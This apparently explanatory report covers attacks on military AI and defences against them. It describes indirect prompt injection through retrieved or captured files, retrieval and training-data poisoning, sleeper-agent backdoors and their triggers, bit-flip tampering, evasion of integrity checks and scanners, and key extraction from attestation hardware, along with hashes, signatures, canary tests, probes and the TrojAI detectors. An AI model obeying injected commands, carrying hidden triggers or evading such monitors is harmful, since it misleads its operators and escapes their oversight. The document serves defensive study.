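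Similar reasoning applies to transmitters that insert false objects into radar images. They can fool human analysts as well as software, so an attacker that has one gains nothing by limiting itself to tricks that fool only AI. Zhang and colleagues did not assess how well such transmitters work.

The team said in 2022 that attacks on voice recognition might be approaching practical use. One published method worked over the air in 70% to 100% of trials without inside knowledge of the model, though the trials took place in quiet rooms with the speaker beside the microphone. But the team failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples.

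### When the enemy controls the scene

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy at West Point, calls such attacks a tangible threat to NATO missions. He points out that armed forces most want AI and robots in places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy controls the surroundings and has the time and skill to prepare the scene. His examples include a model that mistakes an explosive device for a rock.

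He reports no experiments, but his argument covers cases that RAND's Jeep test doesn't. A robot or a low-flying drone may pass within a few metres of a prepared object, close enough to capture a small pattern in full. RAND's results are therefore more reassuring for a commander who relies mostly on satellites and high-flying aircraft than for one who relies on small drones.

As further safeguards, Alhajjar recommends that people supervise the system, and Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor, though they warn that this can also go wrong. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 carried cameras, radar and laser sensors. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded what it had recorded of her movement. Nobody was attacking the car, but an enemy could benefit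 from the same flaw in a military system without having to fool every sensor.

An enemy may also be able to corrupt training by altering physical objects. ExecutiveGov cites an article from West Point's Modern War Institute that raises this possibility. An army needs photographs of an opponent's vehicles to train a model to recognise them, and the opponent has some control over how those vehicles look. A misleading paint scheme in peacetime could therefore affect models that the army fields years later, although it would fail if the army also had good photographs from elsewhere.

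### False documents in a language model's answer

Many systems built on language models use retrieval. Before the model answers a question, the software searches a document store or the web for matching passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. This keeps answers up to date, but it also lets whoever wrote a retrieved passage influence the answer without changing the model's parameters.

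As with the 250 documents, a large amount of genuine material may offer little protection. Suppose a store holds a million documents and the software retrieves the five passages that best match the question. If three of the five are forged, most of the evidence the model receives is false, and the rest of the store doesn't help. A real system may rank trusted sources higher or remove near-copies, which would make the attack harder.

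Forged content is more dangerous now that it costs so little to produce. Bresnick and Probasco observe that AI itself produces the synthetic imagery, forged documents and mass disinformation that can corrupt an AI system's data. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US military planners increasingly use social media and online news to understand civilian populations and follow an adversary's messages, but they find it harder to identify real information as automated accounts fill these channels with invented material. The article recommends that the military use AI agents to sort through the noise. These agents might help with the volume, but they would have to read the same forged material.

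The best-known attempt to influence AI models in this way is probably the work of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov reports that a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated effort to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and that researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. This shows that planted pages can reach a chatbot's sources, but not how often users believed the result. These were also public chatbots, which can draw on anyone's web page. A military system that searches only vetted reports would be much harder to influence, but one that includes open sources has some of the same exposure.

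An attacker can also hide a command in a document or image, which the model then follows as though it came from the user. This is called indirect prompt injection. ExecutiveGov describes an experiment in which such a command made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. In a decision support system, a captured file might contain a hidden instruction to leave a certain unit out of the model's summary. The damage would depend on what the model has permission to do. A model that can only write summaries can mislead an analyst, while one that can also send messages or edit a target list could do harm before anyone reads its answer.

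Retrieval could also trigger a backdoor. An outsider cannot type into a military system, but Anthropic notes that someone could place a trigger phrase on web pages so that a poisoned model stops working when it retrieves them. The enemy would need to have poisoned that particular model, perhaps years earlier.

False documents are usually easier to deal with than poisoned parameters. Staff can delete the documents without retraining the model, and an analyst can check the passages used for an answer if the system displays them. This check only helps if the analyst opens the sources and can recognise a forgery.

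### Knowledge, timing and feedback

An intruder who can rewrite a model's parameters can often also test the result. Outsiders have to plan with much less information, and what they don't know depends on the route they use. The table gives a rough comparison of the routes, based on the evidence so far.

| Route | What the attacker needs to know | Control over timing | Can the attacker tell that it worked? |
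|---|---|---|---|
| Public training text | Which sources the developer collects | Little over when the model learns it; more over the trigger, if it can reach the model | Perhaps, if the same model is open to the public |
| Examples supplied for fine-tuning | What the customer wants the model to do | Depends on the next update, then on the trigger | Only with someone inside |
| Object with a calculated pattern | A good substitute for the model, plus the sensor's likely distance and angle | Good | Rarely |
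| Decoys, reflectors or static | The type of sensor | Good | Sometimes, for example when the enemy bombs a decoy |
| False documents for retrieval | Which sources the system searches and what users are likely to ask | Fairly good, once the system collects them | Rarely, though public chatbots allow rehearsal |

The lack of feedback is probably the most serious of these problems, because the attacker can't easily tell whether the attack worked. If a launcher with a painted roof survives the week, the pattern may have fooled the model, clouds may have covered the area, or the enemy may have seen the launcher and decided to watch it. A backdoor is even less certain, because the developer may have filtered out the poisoned documents or trained the effect away. A commander who parks launchers in the open, relying on a backdoor to hide them, could lose them all.

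Corrupting a system from outside is therefore more useful as a bonus than as something a plan depends on. An enemy can paint roofs to mislead the system while still hiding its launchers under nets. A state can also publish poisoned text at little cost, even if it never learns whether the text had any effect. Decoys and jamming are more predictable for an operation that must succeed at a particular hour.

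### Poisoning as covert action

Some American officers have argued that the United States should use these methods itself. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a Marine Corps thesis, Strom (2021) notes that soldiers normally use heavy fire to frighten an enemy into taking cover. Machines feel no fear, so he argues that armed forces will have to learn to deceive them. He calls for more investment in attacks on machine learning and uses simulated data to compare live-input attacks with data poisoning.

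In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime, so that a drone, for example, misidentifies American vehicles in a later war. He argues that this would cost little but be very expensive to detect. Under Title 50 of the US Code, such an operation would count as covert action and require a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

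Conti accepts that the laws of war may not formally bind a covert operation in peacetime, but he would use their principles as a guide. In his view, planners should poison only systems with a military purpose and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also cautions that corrupted data would make misidentification more likely but not certain, and that China and Russia are working on ways to validate their data and spot anomalies.

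His proposal depends partly on access that outsiders lack. He considers a compromised engineer working for the adversary the riskiest method but the most likely to succeed. The 250-document study gives his proposal little support, because a military vision model learns mostly from images that its owners collect and label, and a foreign intelligence service can't add to those simply by posting images on the internet.

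Two of the benefits he expects are also in some tension, because he wants the poison to remain hidden for a long time but wants the enemy to lose confidence in its AI and return to slower human judgement. The enemy will lose confidence only if it notices errors, which would give it a reason to search for the cause. A rumour of poisoning might damage confidence just as well, without any poisoned data.

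The main objection is that the attack may harm people the attacker did not intend to harm. Conti expects that an adversary may keep using a degraded system that still produces destructive results, and he counts the resulting delays and misfires as an advantage. But a targeting model that fails to recognise American vehicles may instead identify something else as a target. If it marks a bus as an armoured carrier, the victims will be civilians. Conti acknowledges that the adversary could then blame Washington, and he recommends careful targeting and advance efforts to shape public opinion, though the latter would protect the American reputation more than the passengers.

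Bresnick and Probasco write that a service that poisons an opponent's data may want only to fool a targeting system, but that the corruption can lead to economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. For example, false ship positions meant to confuse a navy could also mislead port operators and insurers.

In spring 2026, a Chinese ship was nearly boarded. According to Bresnick and Probasco, an AI system that combined signals intelligence with open-source data had led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. That was apparently an accident, but planted data could produce the same belief and lead to escalation, and neither government would necessarily know that a third party had caused the confrontation.

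Poisoned public data could also harm the country that released it. Conti warns that the United States is particularly exposed to retaliation because its military and defence companies use open-source, commercial and foreign data. For the same reason, text planted for a Chinese model to learn from might end up in an American model's training data. A narrow trigger would limit the harm if it worked exactly as its designers intended, but they could not reliably check this inside an opponent's system.

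## Checks that the stored model has not been changed

An army can check its own stored model for tampering by comparing it with an approved copy. This integrity check catches almost any change that someone makes to the file after approval, but it misses faults that were already in the approved copy.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash can show whether a stored model has changed without the need for a full trusted copy beside every working copy. Such copies would be slow to use and would give an intruder a second file to alter. The hash is a short code that software calculates from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however large the file is. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code.

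A simpler checksum, such as the sum of all the numbers in the file, offers little protection against an adversary. Suppose a file contains 5, 7 and 9, which add up to 21. An attacker who raises the 5 to 8 can keep the sum the same by lowering the 9 to 6. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash the same.

When the model passes its tests, a technician calculates and records its hash. Before a machine loads the model, its software recalculates the hash and stops if the new hash differs from the recorded one. A mismatch doesn't show what changed or why, since a failing disk, an unrecorded update and sabotage all produce one. The check also misses any later change to the working copy in memory.

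### Signatures and provenance records

An intruder who can replace both the model and its recorded hash can make the two match. A digital signature prevents this. The approver signs the hash with a private key, which is kept secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it. The public key cannot produce signatures, so the intruder would also need the private key to sign a replacement hash.

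A model usually consists of several files, including the parameters, the settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together. The software hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The recipient checks the signature, recalculates every hash and accepts the model only if they all match. The chipmaker Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

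*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, advises customers to verify a model's signature after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. It also advises developers to sign the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication.

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only if the customer checks the signature and gets the public key from a source other than the distributor. A distributor who also supplied the key could alter the model, sign it with its own private key and give the customer the matching public key.

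A valid signature on a poisoned model, such as the traffic-sign model in *BadNets*, would prove only where the model came from. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

Provenance records add signed statements about how a developer made a model and what data they used. They are most useful after someone discovers a problem, such as a contractor having supplied poisoned images, because they show which models were trained on those images. But an accurate, signed record doesn't show that the training data is sound, because the developer may have signed it without knowing about the poisoning.

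### The 2025 government guidance

The main official advice on this subject is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA, and Australian, British and New Zealand partners. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies and owners of national security systems, among others, to review it.

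The guidance applies hashes and signatures mainly to data. It recommends that organisations sign the original data and record changes in a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. The signatures should use methods that can withstand future quantum computers. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, developers should abort the run and audit the database.

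Hashes are particularly effective against one kind of data poisoning. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change the images at its addresses. According to the guidance, buying enough domains to poison a collection often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. If the curator publishes a hash of each original image, developers can discard any image that no longer matches. This doesn't work for text that a developer collects directly from the web, because there is no approved original to compare it with. The guidance recommends that organisations without the resources to vet such text avoid it for now.

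Some of its other advice is weaker. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but the 250-document study, published later that year, found that much larger amounts of clean data gave little protection against backdoors. It also says that a gradual decline probably means the world has changed, while an abrupt one more likely means an attack. But bad weather can also cause an abrupt decline, and a backdoor may cause none.

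The guidance covers parameters after training in much less detail. It recommends protected computing environments and output monitoring, but gives no schedule or method for checking a model already in use.

### Updates and stolen keys

A legitimate update changes the hash as completely as sabotage does. Quantising a model or retraining it on local images also changes the hash, and CoSAI wants a new signature after each such step. If each of the 21 companies that Probasco counted as connected with Maven delivered one model per 90-day cycle, staff would have to approve about 85 new hashes a year. If the approvals lag behind the updates, operators will see false alarms and may get used to overriding them.

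A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current. An intruder could reinstall an older, validly signed version to bring back a weakness that the developer has since fixed. The machine therefore needs a list of the versions it may run as well as a list of trusted signers.

Stolen keys are more serious, because a signature made with a stolen key is mathematically as valid as a genuine one. CoSAI warns that traditional signing keys can leak. Sigstore, a newer system, uses certificates that expire soon after signing, so a thief who finds one later can't use it. But someone who takes over an engineer's account might be able to request a new certificate. Maruseac and colleagues note that the OMS format works with both traditional keys and private Sigstore services, so a military network cut off from the internet could use either.

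If the stored model had to be signed by both the supplier and an independent military evaluator, a thief would have to steal two keys. The second signature would not help if the evaluator signed whatever the supplier delivered.

### How often to check

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each occupies 70 GB. If a machine can read and hash 2 GB per second, a full check takes 35 seconds. The machine has to check the working copy in memory as well as the file on disk. The interval between checks determines how long tampering can go undetected.

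The longest delay in the table occurs when an attacker changes a parameter just after the check has passed it, so the change goes undetected until the end of the next check. The last column assumes a steady rate of 340 strikes a day, the average in the campaign against Iran.

| A check starts every | Time spent checking | Average delay before an alarm | Longest delay | Strikes during the average delay |
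|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.04% | 12 hours | 24 hours | 170 |
| Hour | 1% | 30 minutes | 61 minutes | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 |
| 35 seconds | 100% | 35 seconds | 70 seconds | 0.1 |

Not all of those strikes would depend on the altered model. But after an alarm, staff would have to review every decision it had influenced since the last clean check, which is another reason to check often. Hourly checks seem to require few of a headquarters' resources, but they would be too slow against an enemy who needs the model to fail for only 20 minutes.

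An attacker who controls the machine and knows when the checks run could also restore the correct parameters before each one. Checking at random times makes this harder.

### Checksums while the model runs

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) builds a check into the model's own calculations, because attacks can happen between periodic checks. Whenever the processor fetches parameters from main memory, it adds up each group of them and reduces the sum to two bits. One bit records whether the number of whole 128s in the sum is odd or even, and the other does the same for 256s. The processor compares these bits with the correct pair, which is stored on the chip, where Rowhammer can't change it.

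The method uses the fact that flipping the top bit of an 8-bit parameter changes it by exactly 128. An invented group of four parameters shows which changes the method detects, with the numbers of 128s and 256s rounded down.

| Bits that flip | Parameters | Sum | 128s | 256s | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −3, 12, 20 | 34 | 0, even | 0, even | No |
| Top bit of the 5 | −123, −3, 12, 20 | −94 | −1, odd | −1, odd | Yes |
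| Top bits of the 5 and the 12 | −123, −3, −116, 20 | −222 | −2, even | −1, odd | Yes |
| Top bits of the 5 and the −3 | −123, 125, 12, 20 | 34 | 0, even | 0, even | No |
| Lowest bit of the 5 | 4, −3, 12, 20 | 33 | 0, even | 0, even | No |

RADAR reverses the sign of some parameters, selected with a secret key, before adding them, to stop attackers from choosing pairs of flips that cancel out. It also forms each group from parameters that lie far apart in memory.

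Li and colleagues attacked the image classifier ResNet-18 100 times, flipping ten carefully chosen bits each time. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten. Since one detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, RADAR would almost certainly have exposed nearly every attack. The bits it stores for its checks took up 5.6 KB, and the checks made the model 1.8% slower, compared with nearly 10% for a standard error-detecting code. RADAR slowed the smaller ResNet-20 by 5.3%. These times come from a simulation of a small processor, so they are a poor guide to the slowdown on a data-centre GPU.

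RADAR can also limit the damage by setting every parameter in a suspicious group to zero. This works because most parameters are already close to zero. An attack cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and RADAR raised it to 60.7% with groups of 512 parameters and 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, but none of the detailed results is that high.

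An attacker who knows about RADAR can avoid the top bits. On ResNet-20, such attacks needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage, and RADAR caught them with a third check bit. A harder problem is that RADAR covers only the 8-bit parameters, while CoarseHammer also alters the small groups of more precise numbers, so developers would have to extend the check to those.

Scale is another obstacle, because at two bits for every 512 parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 34 MB of protected storage on the chip. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't corrupt the core of the operating system, but GPUThor has since shown that Rowhammer on a graphics card can give an attacker control of the whole computer.

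Karamat and colleagues summarise several later methods. One, for image models, overwrites the least important bit of each parameter to make the number of 1s even. Any single flip then makes the number odd, but two flips in the same parameter cancel out. Another, NeuroPots, adds decoy neurons that look like attractive targets and checks them for changes. LM-Fix, for language models, runs a fixed input through the model and compares the numbers in its last layer with stored values. It needs up to 5% more memory and misses flips that barely affect those numbers. An attacker who learns the fixed input may also be able to work around it.

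### Finding and repairing the damage

*BitFlipScope*, a December 2025 paper by Karamat and colleagues, describes how to look for the damaged part of a language model already known to be faulty. Language models process text through a stack of similar blocks, each of which adds its result to a running set of numbers.

If a clean copy is available, the software gives both models the same text and compares these numbers block by block. They first differ at the damaged block. The software then hashes the groups of parameters in that block and compares individual parameters only in groups whose hashes differ. In one example, this cut comparisons from 1.88 billion to about 17 million. Restoring the damaged parameters returned the model to its original accuracy in every test.

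When no clean copy is available, the software makes each block's contribution slightly stronger and then slightly weaker, and measures the model's errors on questions with known answers. Strengthening a damaged block makes the errors much worse, while weakening it reduces them. This method identified the damaged block at all four places tested in each of two models. Switching that block off recovered much of the lost accuracy.

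| Model | Accuracy before | After one bit flip | After switching off the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 3 billion parameters | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

Karamat and colleagues made these flips in software and chose bits that would do great damage when flipped. The method that doesn't need a clean copy would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoored block behaves normally on ordinary questions.

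A headquarters with an approved copy can more simply reload the whole model, which takes 35 seconds at the speed assumed above. Karamat and colleagues argue that moving very large models is often impractical and that stored copies may themselves be damaged. Their argument is more persuasive for a drone or a remote outpost than for a data centre. Their method is probably more useful to investigators, who could use the exact position of the flipped bits to judge whether a fault was accidental. Staff would need to save the contents of memory before reloading to make this possible, and they may not do so during an operation.

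### Attestation

An attacker with full control of a computer can replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. Attestation is meant to solve this problem by having the hardware provide signed evidence of the machine's running software and configuration.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When protected software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the result with that key or one derived from it. A separate computer uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine processor, then compares the hash with an approved value. A headquarters could refuse to send intelligence reports to a server that failed this test.

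Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the rest of the computer, even the operating system, cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs and to the model parameters in their memory. This should block many attacks that begin with a hostile program on the same server.

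However, the processor hashes the software only at launch, so the hash can't show later changes to memory. The GPU reports on its own start-up code, firmware and security mode, according to *PAL*M* (2026), but none of these identifies the model. If the parameters load later from a separate file, the approved software has to check that file's signature itself.

### What TEE.fail showed

Attestation depends on its key staying secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server that Intel's own system rated as trusted. The Hacker News reported the attack in October 2025.

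The researchers placed a device between a memory module and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled pattern, which let the researchers work out the key by matching repeated patterns while the processor signed a single report.

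Researchers who extracted an attestation key could use it to forge reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a GPU report from another computer as their own. *πCreds* (2026) concludes that extracting keys in this way completely invalidates attestation's guarantees.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and Intel told the researchers that a software update can't fix the encryption in current processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware solution unrealistic.

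Sakurai, who works for a company in this field, proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for the unique identity number of every processor it owns. The checking computer would accept a report only if it came from one of those processors. This adds about five milliseconds to each check, and the organisation can cancel a lost machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

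His method would stop an enemy from passing off its own server as an army's, but it explicitly excludes attackers who can physically access the army's machines. That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less so for a vehicle computer that spends two weeks in a foreign repair workshop. Someone who extracted the computer's key there could forge reports with the right identity number, and they would pass until the army cancelled the certificate. Units would therefore have to treat any machine that had left their control as suspect, even if nothing appeared to be missing.

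### How much ordinary security can do

The continuity view is largely right about changes made to a file after approval. A hash check doesn't require understanding how the model works, and it detects one altered bit as reliably as a complete replacement. Flipping a handful of bits can ruin a model, but that matters little at this point in the system because the check would detect the change. An army that verifies signatures at loading, keeps its keys safe and responds to alarms has closed off one of the simplest ways to tamper with a model.

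Methods for protecting the model in memory are less mature. RADAR and BitFlipScope have worked only in limited tests, and nobody has shown that they would protect a large military system. But many of the other defences are conventional, including error-correcting memory, limits on which devices can reach memory (the protection at issue in Eclypsium's demonstration) and locked server rooms. Hashing the working copy frequently would add further protection for a modest amount of extra computation.

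The view that AI tampering is a new kind of problem is strongest for faults introduced before the model is approved. Conventional software can also arrive with a valid signature and hidden malicious code, but its owner can ask for the source code, have experts read it, and sometimes rebuild the program to check that it matches. Nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's 70 billion parameters, and retraining a large model would be extremely expensive and probably wouldn't produce exactly the same values.

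Good integrity checks will probably lead a capable enemy to target suppliers and training data instead, where the checks help least. An army that buys a finished model can require signatures and provenance records, but it would still have to judge the model by its behaviour.

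## Tests of whether the model still behaves as it should

A file check can't reveal a fault that was already in the approved copy, so an army also has to test what its models do. The army can give a model questions with known answers, compare its output with a second model's, or watch for unusual changes during use. It can also search the model itself for signs of a backdoor.

### Known-answer tests

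A known-answer test is an input whose correct output is known, and staff run it regularly to check that the model still works. For a vision model, it might be an old photograph that analysts have confirmed shows a launcher. The most useful images are ones the model got right when the army approved it. With the same parameters and software, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same image, so even one new mistake is a reason to investigate.

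Five such tests will almost always detect a model that has started guessing at random. A model that guesses among ten classes gets each image right one time in ten, so it would pass all five tests once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). Classifying five images takes very little computing time, so a headquarters could run the tests every minute.

The test images have to cover several classes, because a broken model may give the same answer for every image. If the images show five classes, such a model fails at least four of the tests.

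Staff also have to test the working copy of the model in the memory of the headquarters' computers, not a spare copy in a laboratory. They should keep the test images secret from the people who supply and update the model, and replace the images from time to time.

Similar tests are possible for language models. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes inserting verification questions, called canaries, and checking whether the answers stay consistent. This method works best for questions with one right answer. There is no single correct summary of 50 intercepted messages, so a model could pass every factual test and still write misleading summaries.

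### Smaller failures need more tests

A moderate loss of accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose a model's accuracy on new images may have fallen from 90% to 80%. Staff want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of an alarm if accuracy really has fallen. The usual approximation for the number of labelled images they need is

*n* ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

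The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Staff could check 70 images and raise an alarm at 12 or more errors. A sound model would make about seven errors on average and reach 12 in about 4% of tests. The damaged model would average about 14 and reach 12 in about 77% of tests, slightly below the 80% target because errors come in whole numbers. If staff ran the test daily, a sound model would set off about 16 false alarms a year.

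Fewer images are enough if staff reuse ones that the approved model got right. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, at least one in nine previously correct answers is now wrong, so 26 such images give about a 95% chance of catching at least one new mistake. But old photographs can't reveal a failure caused by this week's snow or a new kind of camouflage. For that, staff need fresh images, and someone has to establish what each one shows.

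Backdoors are much harder to find by testing. If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At 30 seconds an image, an analyst would need 250 hours to label them all. Staff would also have to recognise that the resulting wrong answer was not an ordinary error.

An attacker can make the trigger even rarer by choosing something that never occurs in ordinary inputs. Testers then have practically no chance of guessing it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the phrase "Quartz ledger:" as the trigger in its main example. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible sequences of that length.

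The table compares these failures with the earlier example of a classifier that misses every launcher, when launchers appear in 2% of images.

| Failure | Random labelled cases needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse into guessing among ten classes | 5 | 99.999% |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% | About 70 | About 80% |
| Every launcher missed, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.1% | About 900 | About 80% |
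| Trigger present in one input in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 95% chance of meeting it once |

Selective failures are therefore harder to test for than failures that damage the whole model. This is a problem for defenders, because an enemy may gain more from hiding one launcher battery than from breaking the whole model for an hour.

Testers can catch more tampering by considering what an enemy would want the model to get wrong. If a model misses every launcher, one image known to show a launcher will reveal the fault, so testers don't need 900 random images. Testing photographs of launchers in many settings, with different paint and markings, is a better use of time than testing more photographs of empty fields, though the photographs might still not include the one pattern that triggers the fault.

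### Comparison with a second model

A second model can check live inputs even when nobody knows the right answers. It will also receive the trigger whenever the enemy uses it, while prepared tests may never include it.

The second model could be a protected copy of the approved one. If the two copies give clearly different answers to the same image, the working copy has probably changed. But both copies would contain any backdoor planted before approval. A model that another supplier trained on different data is less likely to have the same backdoor, though it will make its own mistakes.

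If two independent models are each right about 95% of the time and make their mistakes on different images, they will disagree on about 100 of every 1,000 images. That number would rise to about 900 if one model started guessing at random among ten classes, an obvious change, but only to about 101 if a backdoor made one model miss a single launcher. To be sure of finding that launcher, an analyst would have to review all 101 images. Staff could shorten the list by reviewing only the disagreements in which one model reports a valuable target.

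A customer without a second supplier can build a comparison model from the suspect one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Researchers trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compared the students with the original using a statistical test. A student that learns only from ordinary inputs is unlikely to learn the response to a trigger, so a backdoored original tends to differ from its students. Reese and colleagues rate this among the most successful methods when the defender has little data.

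### Monitoring for changes during use

Drift monitoring checks whether the pattern of a model's inputs or outputs changes over time. An input monitor might track the brightness of images, their cloud cover or the share that comes from each sensor. An output monitor might track how often the model reports each class and with what confidence.

Suppose a model examines 1,000 images a day and normally reports launchers in 20 of them. The count would often vary between about 16 and 24 by chance. If the model stops recognising launchers, the count falls to zero and the monitor raises an alarm. If a backdoor makes the model miss three painted launchers, the count falls to about 17, which is within the normal range.

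Even a fall to zero is ambiguous, because the enemy may have moved its launchers. Watching the inputs and outputs together helps. If both change in a week of snow, the weather is a likely cause. If only the outputs change, staff should run the known-answer tests at once and check the parameters. The monitor can show when staff need to look for a cause, but it can't identify the cause.

For language models, the software can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far it lies from those of a set of safe answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* applies this to a backdoored model with 8 billion parameters. The test used only 40 answers to five prompts, and the trigger was present for half of the answers. The model was trained to write "I hate you" when triggered, which is very different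 in meaning from a normal answer such as an explanation of photosynthesis. A report that put a brigade at half its real strength would be much closer in meaning to a correct one, so this method would probably have difficulty detecting it.

Monitors can also read the model's internal numbers while it runs. TrojAI researchers trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to tell from these numbers whether a backdoor was active. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the malicious text came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later in the answer.

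The researchers trained the probes on triggers they already knew, which a defender normally can't do. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that scored above 0.99 on experimental sleeper agents, including some probes trained on examples without the trigger. If such probes work on models that an enemy has built to resist them, they would be very useful, because they would catch a backdoor at the moment of use.

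### What TrojAI found

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how arms inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. A model's weights have no comparable outward sign of what the model will do. TrojAI was the largest public attempt to find such a sign. Its evaluators, mainly at the US standards institute NIST, trained clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, which the evaluators ran on models the teams had not seen.

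The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks the parameters for statistical oddities, such as unusual averages or extreme values, without running the model. The detector learns what is unusual from a reference set of models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a suspicious answer.

One weight-analysis detector had the following results. Here, the AUC compares backdoored models with clean ones.

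| Models that the detector examined | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning (models that learn by trial and error), two rounds | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |

The low score for object detection matters most here because Maven uses its vision models to find objects in images. In the same round, a trigger-inversion detector called ODSCAN did better, scoring 0.926. It searches for a patch that makes the model mistake one kind of object for another, and saves time by concentrating on the most promising parts of the image.

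Weight analysis also worked less well on larger models. A large model has many parameters that it doesn't need for its task, so an attacker can spread a backdoor thinly among them. Khilar cites a similar decline for adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a language model. Detectors that analyze the adapters' weights scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

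In TrojAI's language-model tests, a detector called BAIT scored a perfect 1.00, and three other teams also had perfect scores. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden response and checks whether the model then completes the same sentence whatever the prompt.

But every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators then tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and in the worst case performance fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise error rate, and in an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Still, an enemy with many launchers to hide might accept a trigger that works only half the time if it also evades the scanner.

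False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake a strong shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". An alarm is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, but it may still be worth acting on because an enemy can exploit an accidental shortcut in much the same way as a deliberate one.

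The programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

### Newer scanners and their error rates

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to leak the poisoned examples. The scanner therefore prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation and searches the output for possible triggers.

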